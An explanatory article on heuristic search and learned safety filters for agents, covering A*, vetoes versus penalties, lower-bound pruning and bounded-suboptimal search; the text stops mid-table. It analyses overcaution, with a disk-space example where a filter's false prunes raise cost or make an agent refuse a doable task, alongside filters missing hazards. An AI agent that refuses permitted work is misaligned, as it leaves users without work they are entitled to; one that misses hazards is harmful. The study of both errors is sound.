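# When learned safety heuristics wrongly prune acceptable options from an agent's search

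## Search, pruning and the two errors of a safety filter

Heuristic search is a way to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal when there are too many sequences to try them all. It relies on a heuristic, a quick estimate of what lies beyond the steps considered so far. Most heuristics estimate a remaining quantity, such as distance or time. A safety heuristic estimates harm, and an agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions) uses it to discard, penalise or reroute options that look dangerous. Engineers often train these estimates from data instead of writing them by hand, and the trained estimates sometimes overstate the harm, so the agent discards acceptable options. This makes no difference when an equally good option remains, but it can also cause the agent to fail the whole task.

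### How a planner decides where to look

A search problem consists of states (ways the world can be), actions that turn one state into another, a starting state and at least one goal state. Each action has a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions from the starting state to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. On a road map, the states are cities, the actions are drives between neighbouring cities, and a plan is a route.

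The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten actions available at every step, there are a hundred two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step ones. It helps to treat sequences that end in the same state as one, but there are often still too many states to search. "Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*" (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) gives the number of states of an ordinary Rubik's Cube as 4.33 × 10^19. No program can examine that many one by one, so it has to skip most of them.

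Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the classic remedy, an algorithm with the name A* (pronounced "A-star"). For a partial plan that ends in state n, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the best path to n found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The algorithm keeps a queue of partial plans and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest f. If that plan ends at a goal, the search stops. Otherwise A* extends it by every available action, computes f for each new plan and adds it to the queue. When the search finds a lower-cost path to a known state, that state's g falls. In an example from the 1968 paper, a direct road to one node costs 7, but a detour through another node costs 3 + 3, so the first node's g drops from 7 to 6.

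The paper's example of h is the airline distance to the destination. No road is shorter than the straight line, so this estimate can be too low but never too high. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel (Helmert, 2026), defines the field's terms for this. The perfect heuristic, h*, maps each state to the true cost of the cheapest way from there to a goal, or to infinity if no way exists. A heuristic is admissible if h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s, so it never overestimates the cost. It is consistent if, for every action leading from s to s′, h(s) is at most the cost of the action plus h(s′).

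Consistency rules out estimates that contradict each other. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael imagine a map on which the estimate is eight at the start and one at a city six units away. If the goal is at least eight units from the start, it cannot be one unit from that city, since six plus one is seven. An admissible heuristic can still contain such contradictions, and A* may then have to return to states it has already expanded.

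In 1968 "admissible" described an algorithm that was certain to find an optimal path; people began applying the word to the estimate later. The paper's first theorem connects the two uses: if h never exceeds h*, A* finds an optimal path. Roughly, an estimate that is too low can make A* spend time on worse paths, but it cannot make A* miss the best one. The queue always contains a node on an optimal path with an f no higher than that path's true cost, so A* expands that node before accepting a worse path.

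An estimate that is sometimes too high loses this guarantee but may still be useful. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggest replacing the straight-line distance with the sum of the east–west and north–south distances. This sum is quicker to compute and usually closer to the real road distance, and the search usually finds the shortest route with less work. Learned heuristics tend to be of this kind. Futuhi and Sturtevant observe that they may outperform traditional heuristics but typically lose admissibility.

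### Vetoes and penalties

A* ranks partial plans and leaves the unpromising ones for later, whereas pruning discards a partial plan and everything that could have followed from it. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of search guided by language models, describes pruning as effectively irreversible within a run. In its example, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a language model scores three possible first steps. It gives 82 points to adding 4 and 8, 80 to dividing 8 by 4, and 76 to dividing 8 by 8. A program that keeps only the two best-scored steps drops the third, so a scoring error of a few points loses the only one of the three that works: 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

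Planning researchers have long accepted this kind of risk for speed. The lecture slides *Automated (AI) Planning* describe FF, a planner that Hoffmann and Nebel published in 2001, as one of the best of its type. The slides also list its pruning technique, which considers only "helpful actions", as incomplete, meaning it can prune every solution to a solvable problem.

A safety heuristic can veto an option, which removes it from the search, or penalize it, which moves it down the queue but lets a strong enough advantage bring it back up. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) describes a system with a version of each. The agent has a harm budget for each episode, and a learned estimate predicts how much harm will follow each action. The hard version filters out actions whose predicted harm exceeds the remaining budget. The soft version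 multiplies an action's weight by e^(−x), where x is the predicted overspend, so an action one unit over budget keeps 37% of its weight and an action five units over keeps less than 1%. The soft version is the default because a hard threshold is sensitive to errors in the estimate, although the two performed similarly in most of the test environments.

### Three ways to free disk space

Suppose an agent must free disk space on a server, and its owner has set a harm limit of 5. A plan is acceptable if it reaches the goal and its true harm stays within the limit. The agent has found three plans, and a learned filter vetoes any plan whose estimated harm is above 5.

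| Plan | Cost | True harm | Estimated harm | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear caches | 6 | 1 | 2 | passes |
| B: delete old builds | 4 | 2 | 6 | vetoes |
| C: delete a shared volume | 2 | 9 | 10 | vetoes |

Without a filter, an agent that minimises cost would pick C and cause harm of 9. With a perfect filter it would pick B at a cost of 4, and with the learned filter it picks A at a cost of 6. The learned filter is right to veto C, but its veto of B is a false prune, which means pruning an option that could have led to an acceptable plan. This false prune raises the cost by 2. If the filter had also scored A above 5, the agent would have had no options left and would have refused a task that it could have done acceptably with either A or B.

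The opposite error is missing a hazard. If the filter had estimated the harm of C at 4, the agent would have deleted the shared volume.

The damage a filter does by blocking acceptable options depends on which ones it blocks and what is left. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable options blocked, doesn't capture this. In the table that rate is one in two. A filter that blocked A and passed B would have had the same rate, but the agent would have lost nothing, since it preferred B.

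The size of an error is also a poor guide to the damage it does. The filter overestimates the harm of all three plans, but only the overestimate for B does damage, because B is the only plan whose estimated and true harm fall on different sides of the limit. The filter ranks the plans correctly, and if its designers had set the veto to apply only above an estimate of 7, the agent would have kept B and still rejected C. The designers could not have known this from the estimates alone, and a higher threshold also admits any truly harmful plan that the filter scores at 6 or 7.

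A penalty would not have ruled B out. If the agent added one unit of cost for every unit by which the estimated harm exceeds 5, plan A would still cost 6, B would rise to 5 and C to 7, so the agent would pick B. With a penalty of only a quarter of a unit, B would cost 4.25 and C 3.25, so the agent would pick C and delete the shared volume. A penalty can therefore keep an acceptable plan available when its harm is overestimated, but it can also let the agent choose a plan whose harm was estimated correctly.

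In control engineering, a safety filter consists of a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safer one, and a rule for switching between the two. A "least-restrictive" filter would make neither error, because it steps in only where the agent would otherwise lose the ability to stay out of harm. This ideal depends on knowing exactly which situations are still recoverable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply safety filters to AI agents and train an approximation of the least-restrictive one.

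They include a fallback because a refusal can itself do harm. A driving agent that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle causes a crash. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusing an action strands the user, and that a refusal reflex tuned to surface cues blocks harmless actions while missing dangerous ones that lack those cues. If that is right, the two errors are only partly a trade-off. Moving the filter's threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but relying on the wrong features causes both.

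### Two meanings of "safe", and an unhelpful "admissible"

AI safety and search theory use the word "safe" differently. In AI safety, a safe agent is roughly one that does no harm, or none beyond a set limit. In search theory, a heuristic is safe if it never declares a false dead end, meaning that h(s) is infinite only when no goal can be reached from s. Karpas and Domshlak, in *Living on the Edge*, find even this too demanding and propose a weaker property, global safety, which requires only that at least one valid plan survive. Neither search property concerns harm, so a heuristic that guides the agent straight to deleting the shared volume can still be safe in the search sense. A filter that vetoes every plan is about as unsafe as possible in that sense, even though it prevents all the harm the plans would have done.

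"Admissible" can cause a worse confusion, because it sounds like a property one would want in a safety filter. Helmert's course includes the theorem that every admissible heuristic is safe in the search sense, because if h(s) is infinite and h* is at least as large, then h* is infinite too. This follows from the fact that an admissible heuristic never overestimates. An admissible estimate of harm would never exceed the least harm with which the agent could still reach the goal. If the harm already done plus this estimate is over the limit, then every way of finishing the plan is over the limit, and pruning it loses nothing acceptable. But an admissible estimate can still let hazards through, since even an estimate of zero harm for everything is admissible.

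Designers of safety filters therefore tend to aim for the reverse. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained an estimator to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. Their simulated robots draw an action, check its estimated risk, and draw again if the estimate is above a threshold. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a method called SOOPER, which closely resembles A*. SOOPER adds the harm done so far to an estimate of the harm to come, as A* adds g and h but with harm in place of cost, and compares the total with a budget. But its estimate is an upper bound on the harm that would follow if the agent took the proposed action and then handed over to a cautious backup policy, with a penalty added wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain.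 When the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over at once.

Pessimism can also be a rule about possible worlds. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a controller that releases an agent's action only if the action is safe in every world still consistent with the evidence. If the evidence leaves open that a colleague needs the old builds, the controller holds back plan B until it has ruled this out, for example with a harmless query.

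A filter causes no false prunes if its estimate of harm is never too high, and misses no hazards if the estimate is never too low. Only an estimate that is exact everywhere guarantees both. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that in practice, underestimates of harm lead learning agents into frequent violations, while overestimates discourage exploration and can leave the agents overly conservative. The filter in the disk-space example is pessimistic about all three plans, so it catches C but also prunes B.

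### What counts as acceptable

In search theory, h* is a fact about the model. Once the map and the road lengths are fixed, the shortest route is determined, and an estimate is either too high or it isn't. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael warned that the investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model adequately represents the real problem. For harm, getting the model right is by far the harder part.

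One approach is to write the harms into the model. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12,279 robot-planning tasks. In one, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can achieve the goal by putting the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the first option adds to a danger counter, because the child can reach the table. A plan is safe only if the counter is zero at the end, which amounts to a harm limit of zero, and software can check this with the same result every time. But the rules depend on judgement. For example, the benchmark also counts it as a danger when a delivery robot interrupts a church service, and reasonable people could differ about how bad that is.

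Where no such rules exist, someone has to judge each case. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, uses an AI judge to decide whether a refusal was justified when fixed policy checks cannot settle it. Whether the agent did something unsafe is a separate question, and the permitted answers include "ambiguous". Zhang and colleagues caution that AI judges can be inconsistent from one evaluation to the next.

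People who disagree about how harmful an action is can also disagree about whether the filter made an error. Suppose one administrator puts the harm of deleting the old builds at 2, and another, who has needed an old build before, puts it at 6. The veto on plan B is a false prune that wasted 2 units of cost by the first administrator's label, but it is correct by the second's, since the filter also estimated the harm at 6.

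## Proofs: when pruning discards no plan that matters

If people agree on how much harm each plan does and where the limit lies, they can prove that certain ways of pruning discard no plan that matters. One way is to prune a partial plan only when no acceptable plan could begin with it, which prevents false prunes. Another is to allow false prunes, even many, but guarantee that at least one good plan remains.

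### Pruning on a lower bound

An electric car's navigation system has to find the quickest route that the battery can cover. This is a resource-constrained shortest path problem, in which the aim is the cheapest path whose use of some resource stays within a limit. Harm can take the place of battery charge. Let r be the harm that a partial plan has done so far, b a lower bound on the harm of finishing it, and B the limit. The rule is to prune the partial plan only if

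r + b > B

Here b is an admissible estimate of harm, so the total harm is at least r + b however the agent finishes the plan. The rule therefore never prunes an acceptable plan.

In "Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A* and Negative Weights", Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025) prove the rule for several resources at once, each with its own limit. To get the lower bounds, their algorithm searches backwards from the goal once per resource, ignoring everything else, and records the least amount of that resource needed to reach the goal from each state. In their worked example, two resources each have a limit of 3. The lowest-cost route has a cost of −1 (the method allows negative costs), but it uses 4 units of the second resource, so the algorithm prunes it and returns routes with a cost of 2.

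If there is only one kind of harm and b is exact, the rule makes no errors in either direction. Whenever r + b is within the limit, the least harmful way of finishing the plan is acceptable, so the partial plan is worth keeping. A looser bound never causes a false prune, but it makes the search examine more partial plans that can't be finished within the limit. With b = 0, the rule prunes a plan only after it has gone over the limit.

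In the disk-space example, the limit is 5 and the learned filter wrongly vetoed plan B. Suppose the designers replace the filter's estimates with lower bounds on each plan's total harm.

| Plan | Cost | True harm | Lower bound on total harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear caches | 6 | 1 | 0 | keeps |
| B: delete old builds | 4 | 2 | 1 | keeps |
| C: delete a shared volume | 2 | 9 | 6 | prunes |

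The rule prunes only C, and the agent picks B at a cost of 4, as it would with a perfect filter. The bound for C is 3 too low, but still high enough to rule C out. If it had been 4, C would have stayed in the search, and the agent would have picked it because it has the lowest cost. The rule therefore needs a check of the finished plan's actual harm. Route planners can do this check with no extra work, since they have exact figures for the charge each road uses. An agent may have only an estimate of the harm it has already done, in which case r must also be a lower bound for the proof to hold.

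### Harm that a later step repairs

In the proof, total harm is the harm so far plus the harm still to come. Suppose the agent can delete the shared volume and then, at an extra cost of 1, restore it from a backup onto another disk, which undoes 8 of the 9 units of harm. The whole plan costs 3 and leaves harm of 1, which makes it the lowest-cost acceptable plan. But after the deletion r is 9. If the designers assumed that no step can have negative harm, b is 0, and the rule prunes the plan before the agent gets to the restore.

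One repair is to let b be negative. Ahmadi and colleagues do this for resources that can be recovered along a path, such as an electric car's energy. If the search counts an available restore as −8, then b after the deletion is −8, the sum is 1, and the plan is kept. The proof still holds unchanged, because b is again a true lower bound. This repair requires that no loop of actions reduces the total each time the agent repeats it. If each apology email reduced the harm total, for example, the agent could keep sending them indefinitely, no lower bound would exist, and the rule could never prune anything.

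A restore doesn't really have a fixed value, though. It undoes 8 units after the shared volume has gone and nothing if the volume is still there. Research on route planning has a closer match in "replenishment" arcs, which reset the accumulated total to zero. *Solving shortest path problems with a weight constraint and replenishment arcs* (2012) gives the example of airline crews, whose duty hours build up until an overnight rest resets them. In the version that Bolívar, Lozano and Medaglia (2014), in *Acceleration strategies for the weight constrained shortest path problem with replenishment*, solve, the total after each step is

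new total = old total × (1 − reset) + the step's own use

where reset is 1 for a replenishment arc and 0 otherwise. The limit applies everywhere along the path. A crew that has worked too long has broken the rules even if it rests afterwards.

Whether a backup makes plan C acceptable therefore depends on what the owner meant by a harm limit of 5. If the limit applies only to the harm that remains at the end, the plan is acceptable and the simple rule wrongly prunes it. If the limit applies at every moment, because colleagues need the files during the outage, deleting the volume immediately exceeds the limit and pruning the plan is correct. In that case b should cover only the harm up to the next possible reset.

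Total harm can also be less than the sum of each step's harm when no step repairs anything. If two steps each take the same website offline for the same hour, and either alone does harm of 3, the two together still do harm of 3. Adding their separate harms gives 6, which is over the limit, so the rule would prune an acceptable plan. Steps can also do more harm together than separately, as deleting a file and its only backup may do. In that case r + b is below the true total, so the rule may miss a hazard but cannot cause a false prune.

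### One surviving plan is enough

A lower bound protects every acceptable plan, though an agent needs only one. Karpas and Domshlak turned this observation into definitions in 2011, weakening the search sense of "safe" (no false dead ends) in two ways:

- A heuristic is globally safe, or G-safe, if every solvable task has at least one valid plan along which the heuristic is finite at every state.
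- It is globally safe with respect to optimality, or GO-safe, if at least one such plan is optimal.

Every safe heuristic is GO-safe. A goal is reachable from each state along an optimal plan, so a safe heuristic is finite at all of them. Every GO-safe heuristic is G-safe, because an optimal plan is a valid plan. Neither implication works in reverse, as the disk-space example shows if only acceptable plans count as valid:

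| The filter vetoes | The agent picks | Cost | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 4 | safe |
| A and C | B | 4 | GO-safe |
| B and C | A | 6 | G-safe |
| A, B and C | nothing | – | none |

Karpas and Domshlak prove that a complete search (one that stops without a plan only when it has nothing left to expand) still finds a plan if it prunes with a G-safe heuristic. Such a heuristic prunes no state on at least one plan. The search begins with that plan's first state in its queue, and each time it expands a state on the plan, it adds the next one. The queue therefore cannot become empty before the search reaches a goal, on this plan or another.

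A second proof shows that A* still finds a best plan if the heuristic is GO-safe and, wherever it is finite, never overestimates the remaining cost. The proof uses a smaller map, without the actions that lead out of the states the heuristic prunes. This map contains no new plans, and because the heuristic is GO-safe, it keeps at least one best plan from the full map. Any best plan on the smaller map is therefore also a best plan on the full map. Removing actions can't lower the remaining cost, so the heuristic's finite estimates are never too high on the smaller map either. By the classic theorem, A* then finds a best plan on the smaller map, and so on the full map.

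A filter can therefore wrongly prune many acceptable plans without making the agent's final plan any worse. If a task has a thousand equally good acceptable plans, the filter can discard 999 of them and the agent still gets a plan as good as the best.

At least one acceptable plan must survive pruning with every step intact. If a filter blocks the first step of one acceptable plan and the last step of the only other one, it has made just two mistakes, but the agent has no acceptable plan left. A filter's designers therefore cannot establish global safety by testing actions one at a time and counting how many acceptable ones get through; they have to check complete plans. This requirement applies to vetoes. A penalty removes no plan, though it can change which one the agent finds first.

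In some planning problems, designers can prove from the structure of the task that a good plan will survive pruning. Karpas and Domshlak (2012) point out in *Optimal Search with Inadmissible Heuristics* that planners already relied on such proofs when they exploited symmetry. If two identical trucks stand at the same depot, a planner can ignore every plan that starts with the second truck, because each has an equally good counterpart that starts with the first. The planner declares false dead ends, but only where a proof guarantees that an equally good plan remains.

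A learned safety filter has no such proof. It vetoes an option because it looks harmful, whether or not a substitute exists. Even in ordinary planning, global safety was easier to define than to achieve. In the slides for their 2011 talk, Karpas and Domshlak ask where one can get a G-safe heuristic and answer, "I don't know." They offered instead a heuristic that judges the path the search has taken so far, rather than the state it has reached.

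### Paths and states

Their method looks for unjustified actions. An action in a plan is unjustified if no later action uses its effects and the goal doesn't require them. Removing such an action leaves a shorter plan that still works, so an optimal plan (here, one with the fewest actions) never contains one. A path is hopeless if every way of continuing it to the goal leaves some action unjustified. No optimal plan starts with a hopeless path, so pruning these paths keeps every optimal plan.

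Karpas and Domshlak use a task with four actions to show where this can go wrong. The agent starts with nothing, and its goal is to perform the action END.

| Action | Needs | Achieves |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | nothing | p1 |
| a2 | p1 | p2 |
| a12 | nothing | p1 and p2 |
| END | p1 and p2 | the goal |

Suppose the search tries a1 and then a12. The second action achieves p1 again, so nothing later can make use of the first, and the search may prune this path. But the path leads to the state in which p1 and p2 both hold, and every plan has to pass through that state, including the best one, a12 followed by END. If the program records the state itself as a dead end, it will reject the state on every later visit and find no solution to a solvable task.

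The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose an agent sends the whole company a false outage alert, which does harm of 6, and then clears the caches. The limit is 5, so the filter is right to prune this path. But if the planner describes a state only by the server's disk, this path ends in the same state as clearing the caches alone. A filter that stores the verdict "over the limit" under that state will later reject plan A, which does harm of 1. Storing the verdict saves a second evaluation, but it causes this error because the verdict depends on r, which can differ between paths to the same state.

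Ahmadi and colleagues deal with this by storing each path's resource totals along with the state it reaches. Their algorithm discards a path only if an earlier path to the same state had no higher path cost and used no more of any resource. In their worked example, two paths reach the same state with resource totals of (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the algorithm keeps both because each uses less of one resource. Comparing paths this way takes more computation when there are more resources. On the largest of their four road maps, which has over a million nodes, the algorithm solved 99 of 100 problems within an hour with two limited resources, and 72 with three.

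Karpas and Domshlak found a condition under which a hopeless path rules out the state it reaches, as well as the path itself. If the path is also a cheapest path to that state, no optimal plan passes through the state. Suppose one did. Replacing the part leading to the state with the hopeless path, which costs no more, would give another optimal plan. All of that plan's actions would then be justified, which contradicts the assumption that the path was hopeless.

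In the four-action example the condition fails, since a12 alone reaches the state in one action instead of two. In general, the path A* has found so far to a state may not be optimal. The remedy is to evaluate the state again whenever A* finds a better path to it. Without this step, A* can discard the best plan because it first reached one of the plan's states by a worse path.

Christen, Pommerening and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* that several planners used estimates that change as the search gathers information, yet relied on classic proofs that assume a fixed estimate for each state. They prove that A* still finds the best plan with changing estimates if the estimate for a state never exceeds the true remaining cost, whatever the search has learned by then. A verdict of "hopeless" stored under a state does not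 meet this condition. In the four-action example, it would set the remaining cost to infinity when the true cost is one action.

With a fixed, consistent estimate, A* never needs to reopen a state it has expanded, but this guarantee can fail if the estimate changes during the search. Christen and colleagues construct a small map on which a changing estimate is admissible and consistent throughout and only ever rises, but the search still expands a state too early, by a suboptimal path. If the search cannot reopen that state, it returns a plan that is not the best. Re-evaluating each state just before expanding it prevents the problem.

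### When a filter pays for itself

Pruning is supposed to save time, but the filter takes time too. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the condition for rules that a planner learns in order to guide its own search: the total benefit of applying the rules must exceed the total cost of testing whether they apply. For a filter, this comes to

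states no longer expanded × time per expansion > filter evaluations × time per evaluation

A filter can therefore prune a great deal and still slow the search down. Tolpin, Beja and colleagues (2013), in "Towards Rational Deployment of Multiple Heuristics in A*", measured this on a sliding-tile puzzle, using an estimate that looks several moves ahead. Without lookahead, the search generated about 1.89 million nodes on average. At a lookahead setting of 6, it generated 890,000 and took 59% of the original time. At a setting of 12, it generated 454,000 but took 93% of the original time, because computing the estimate took nearly as long as the pruning saved.

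The program can also decide state by state whether a slow check is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the check would spare the search from expanding the state, n the number of successors the state has, d the time the check takes and e the time to expand the state. An unnecessary check wastes d. Skipping a useful one wastes e, plus the time to check all n successors, minus the d that the program saved, which makes e + (n − 1)d. Weighting each kind of waste by its probability, Tolpin and colleagues conclude that the program should run the check if

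(1 − pn)d < pe

If a node has two successors and the check has a one-in-four chance of helping, the check is worth running when it takes less than half as long as an expansion. If the chance is one in two, the check is always worth running, because the left side of the condition is zero. On the tile puzzle, a program that used an approximation of this condition did best at a lookahead setting of 10. It generated more nodes than a program that always ran the check (889,000 compared with 612,000), but took 37% of the original time, compared with 84% for the other program.

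In 2011, Karpas and Domshlak found that a large reduction in search can bring little benefit. They added their analysis of unjustified actions to A* with three different admissible heuristics and ran each version on tasks from six planning domains, with 30 minutes per task. The ratios below compare the version with the analysis to the version without it, averaged over the tasks that both solved.

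| Heuristic | Tasks solved, without → with | Expanded states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-CUT | 91 → 90 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Landmarks | 75 → 75 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Goal count | 48 → 51 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

LM-CUT is the clearest test of pruning, because with it the analysis only pruned paths, while with the other two it also improved the estimates. Pruning helped most in a package-delivery domain, where it reduced expanded states to 0.43 of the baseline and time to 0.64, but the planner solved 20 tasks there with or without it. In a block-stacking domain, the search took 6% longer and the analysis pruned nothing, because each action justifies the one before it. Putting down a block empties the robot's hand, and picking one up requires an empty hand. The one task lost with pruning was in a domain about trucks, where the number of expanded states fell by a tenth but the total time rose slightly.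 Karpas and Domshlak attribute such losses to the overhead of tracking unjustified actions.

Protecting only one optimal plan can also mean solving fewer tasks, as Karpas and Domshlak found in their 2012 experiments. They compared a cautious version of pruning, which protected every optimal plan, with an aggressive version, which put the actions in an arbitrary order and protected only the optimal plan that came first in that order. Both are certain to return an optimal plan if they finish. Out of a large collection of planning tasks, the baseline without pruning of either kind solved 531 within the time and memory limits, the cautious version 547 and the aggressive version 514. In two domains, elevators and the puzzle game Sokoban, the aggressive version solved nothing, while the baseline solved 7 and 15 tasks. Karpas and Domshlak explain that the search takes longer to find an optimal plan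 when the others are discarded.

A false prune that does not affect the quality of the final plan can still make that plan harder to find, and an agent with a deadline may run out of time while an acceptable plan is still in its queue. Even so, a safety filter can be worth running for the hazards it catches, even if it takes more time than it saves. Tolpin and colleagues could skip a check knowing that the worst result was a slower search, but an agent that skips a harm check may delete the shared volume.

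## Proofs: how much an overcautious estimate can cost

Engineers can seldom prove that a learned heuristic won't prune a good plan. But if the heuristic only overestimates the cost of options, without removing any, theorems limit how much more the agent's plan can cost than the best plan. Researchers call a search with such a limit bounded-suboptimal.

### Overestimating by a known factor

The classic bounded-suboptimal method is weighted A*, which goes back to Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*. It multiplies an admissible heuristic by a constant w, which is at least 1:

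f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n)

(Pohl wrote the formula as (1 − w)g + w·h, which puts partial plans in the same order once w is rescaled.) With w = 1, weighted A* is ordinary A*. A larger w makes states that seem far from the goal look worse, so the search heads for the goal more directly and often finishes sooner. The inflated estimate can exceed the true remaining cost, so weighted A* may miss the best plan, but the plan it returns costs at most w times as much. "Faster Than Weighted A*" (Thayer and Ruml, 2008) gives a short proof. Let c* be the cost of the best plan.

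1. As in ordinary A*, the queue always contains a state p on the best plan with g(p) + h(p) ≤ c*.
2. Since w is at least 1, g(p) + w·h(p) ≤ w·(g(p) + h(p)) ≤ w·c*.
3. When the search takes a goal from the queue, the goal's f is no higher than p's. At a goal h is zero, so f is just the cost of the finished plan. That cost is therefore at most w·c*.

If the best plan costs 10 and w is 1.5, the agent's plan costs at most 15. It usually costs less, because the second step of the proof also multiplies g(p) by w, which raises the bound unless g(p) is zero. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, ran weighted A* on 35,360 route-finding problems with w = 10. The proof allows routes up to ten times as long as the best, but the average route was only 12% longer.

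The same argument works for a learned heuristic that never exceeds w times the true remaining cost and is zero at every goal. For example, w is 1.5 if the heuristic never overestimates by more than 50%. But designers rarely know such a bound for a trained model.

### Letting an unreliable heuristic choose

Focal search, which Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982, avoids this problem by using two heuristics. One is admissible and decides which partial plans are eligible. The other can be anything, and it picks among them. At each step, the search

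1. computes f = g + h for every partial plan in the queue, using the admissible heuristic, and notes the lowest value, f_min;
2. puts every partial plan with f ≤ w·f_min on a "focal" list;
3. extends whichever plan on that list the second heuristic ranks first.

Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022) give a one-line proof in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*. The queue always contains a state like p above, so f_min is never more than c*. A finished plan from the focal list costs at most w·f_min, and so at most w·c*. The proof doesn't use the second heuristic, so the guarantee holds however badly that heuristic performs.

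Suppose the queue holds three partial plans with f values of 10, 12 and 14, and w is 1.3. The threshold is 13, so the first two are eligible. The search may expand the second first if a learned safety heuristic rates it as less harmful, but it cannot expand the third yet. If the heuristic wrongly rates the first as very harmful, that plan is delayed but stays in the queue. *Multi Graph Search for High-Dimensional Robot Motion Planning* (2026) uses focal search in the same way to explore several regions of a robot's possible movements, and an inadmissible heuristic can determine which eligible state to expand next.

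A poor second heuristic can still waste a lot of time. Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* that a search must both find a plan and raise the lower bound far enough to prove that the plan is good enough. Methods that are good at one of these tasks are often bad at the other. In focal search, the lower bound is f_min, which can rise only after the search extends the partial plans with the lowest f. If the second heuristic keeps avoiding these plans, neither f_min nor the threshold rises. In the example, the plan with an f of 14 becomes eligible only when f_min reaches about 10.8.

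Vu, Le and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Focal Search* that focal search cannot return any plan while f_min is below c*/w. In the main version of their remedy, the search follows the second heuristic with 70% probability at each step and otherwise extends a plan with the lowest f. Such a plan is always eligible, so the guarantee still holds.

The tests used 100 sliding-tile puzzles, three ways of assigning costs to moves, and seven values of w. Each run had a limit of five minutes or five million generated nodes. Ordinary focal search solved 44.3% of the runs, and the new version solved 83.6%. On one puzzle, the new version reduced the number of expansions from 444,774 to 43,972.

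The unguided steps helped much less in pancake sorting, where the program orders a stack by repeatedly flipping the top part. The success rate was 72.0%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary focal search. In one of these problems, f_min was 98 throughout and w was 1.25, so the threshold was 122.5 from the start. Both versions found a plan that cost 117, which was eligible as soon as the search reached it. The version with unguided steps made the same 147 guided expansions as ordinary focal search, plus 30 unguided ones that did not help.

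The unguided steps also help an agent with a learned safety heuristic, because they keep returning the search to the lowest-cost options, however harmful the heuristic rates them. The steps don't have to be random. Fickert and colleagues rotated the search through three queues, one of which holds every partial plan in order of f. On most of their benchmarks, this rotation beat the two leading earlier methods, one of which estimates when raising the lower bound is worthwhile.

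A search can also find a plan first and prove its quality afterwards. The lowest f in the queue is a lower bound on the best cost, no matter how the search has chosen its steps. Thayer and Ruml therefore run weighted A* with a higher weight than the user allows, such as 2 when the limit is 1.5. They then extend the partial plans with the lowest f until the plan they found is provably within the limit or a better one turns up. On planning tasks with tight limits, this often halved the search effort.

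### When nobody knows the factor

Focal search still needs an admissible heuristic alongside the learned one. If only the learned heuristic is available, ordinary A* can use it as h. The bound on how much worse the returned plan can be than the best plan then depends on the heuristic's errors along the best plan.

Suppose A* returns a plan of cost c. At that moment some state v on the best plan is still in the queue, and its f is at least c, or A* would have extended v first. With g*(v) as the lowest possible cost of reaching v, and h*(v) as the true remaining cost, g*(v) + h*(v) equals c*. It follows that

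c − c* ≤ [g(v) − g*(v)] + [h(v) − h*(v)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the search has overpaid to reach v. The second is the heuristic's overestimate at v.

Needlessly long paths become a problem when a program never reopens a state after finding a shorter path to it. Programmers often avoid reopening because it can be very slow. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in "Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A* Search", note that it can require exponentially many steps. In the route-finding tests with w = 10, weighted A* with reopening made 3.28 times as many expansions as ordinary A*, and 91% of weighted A*'s expansions were repeats. Without reopening, weighted A* made 0.30 times as many expansions as ordinary A*.

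Valenzano and colleagues proved a ceiling for searches that don't reopen states. It uses the heuristic's inconsistency on each step of the best plan. For a step from s to s′, this is

h(s) − h(s′) − the cost of the step

or zero if the result is negative. A positive value means that the estimate fell by more than the agent paid. The total loss is at most the sum of these values along the best plan. The first step doesn't count, because the search always expands the starting state first and so never overpays for the next state on the plan.

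If the search does reopen states, Futuhi and Sturtevant show that the queue contains a state on the best plan for which the first bracket is zero. Only the overestimate is left, so the loss is at most the largest overestimate at any state on the best plan.

An example path from Valenzano and colleagues shows how the two ceilings differ. The best plan has six steps and costs 19.

| State | Estimate | True remaining cost | Overestimate | Cost of next step | Inconsistency of next step |
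|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 14 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
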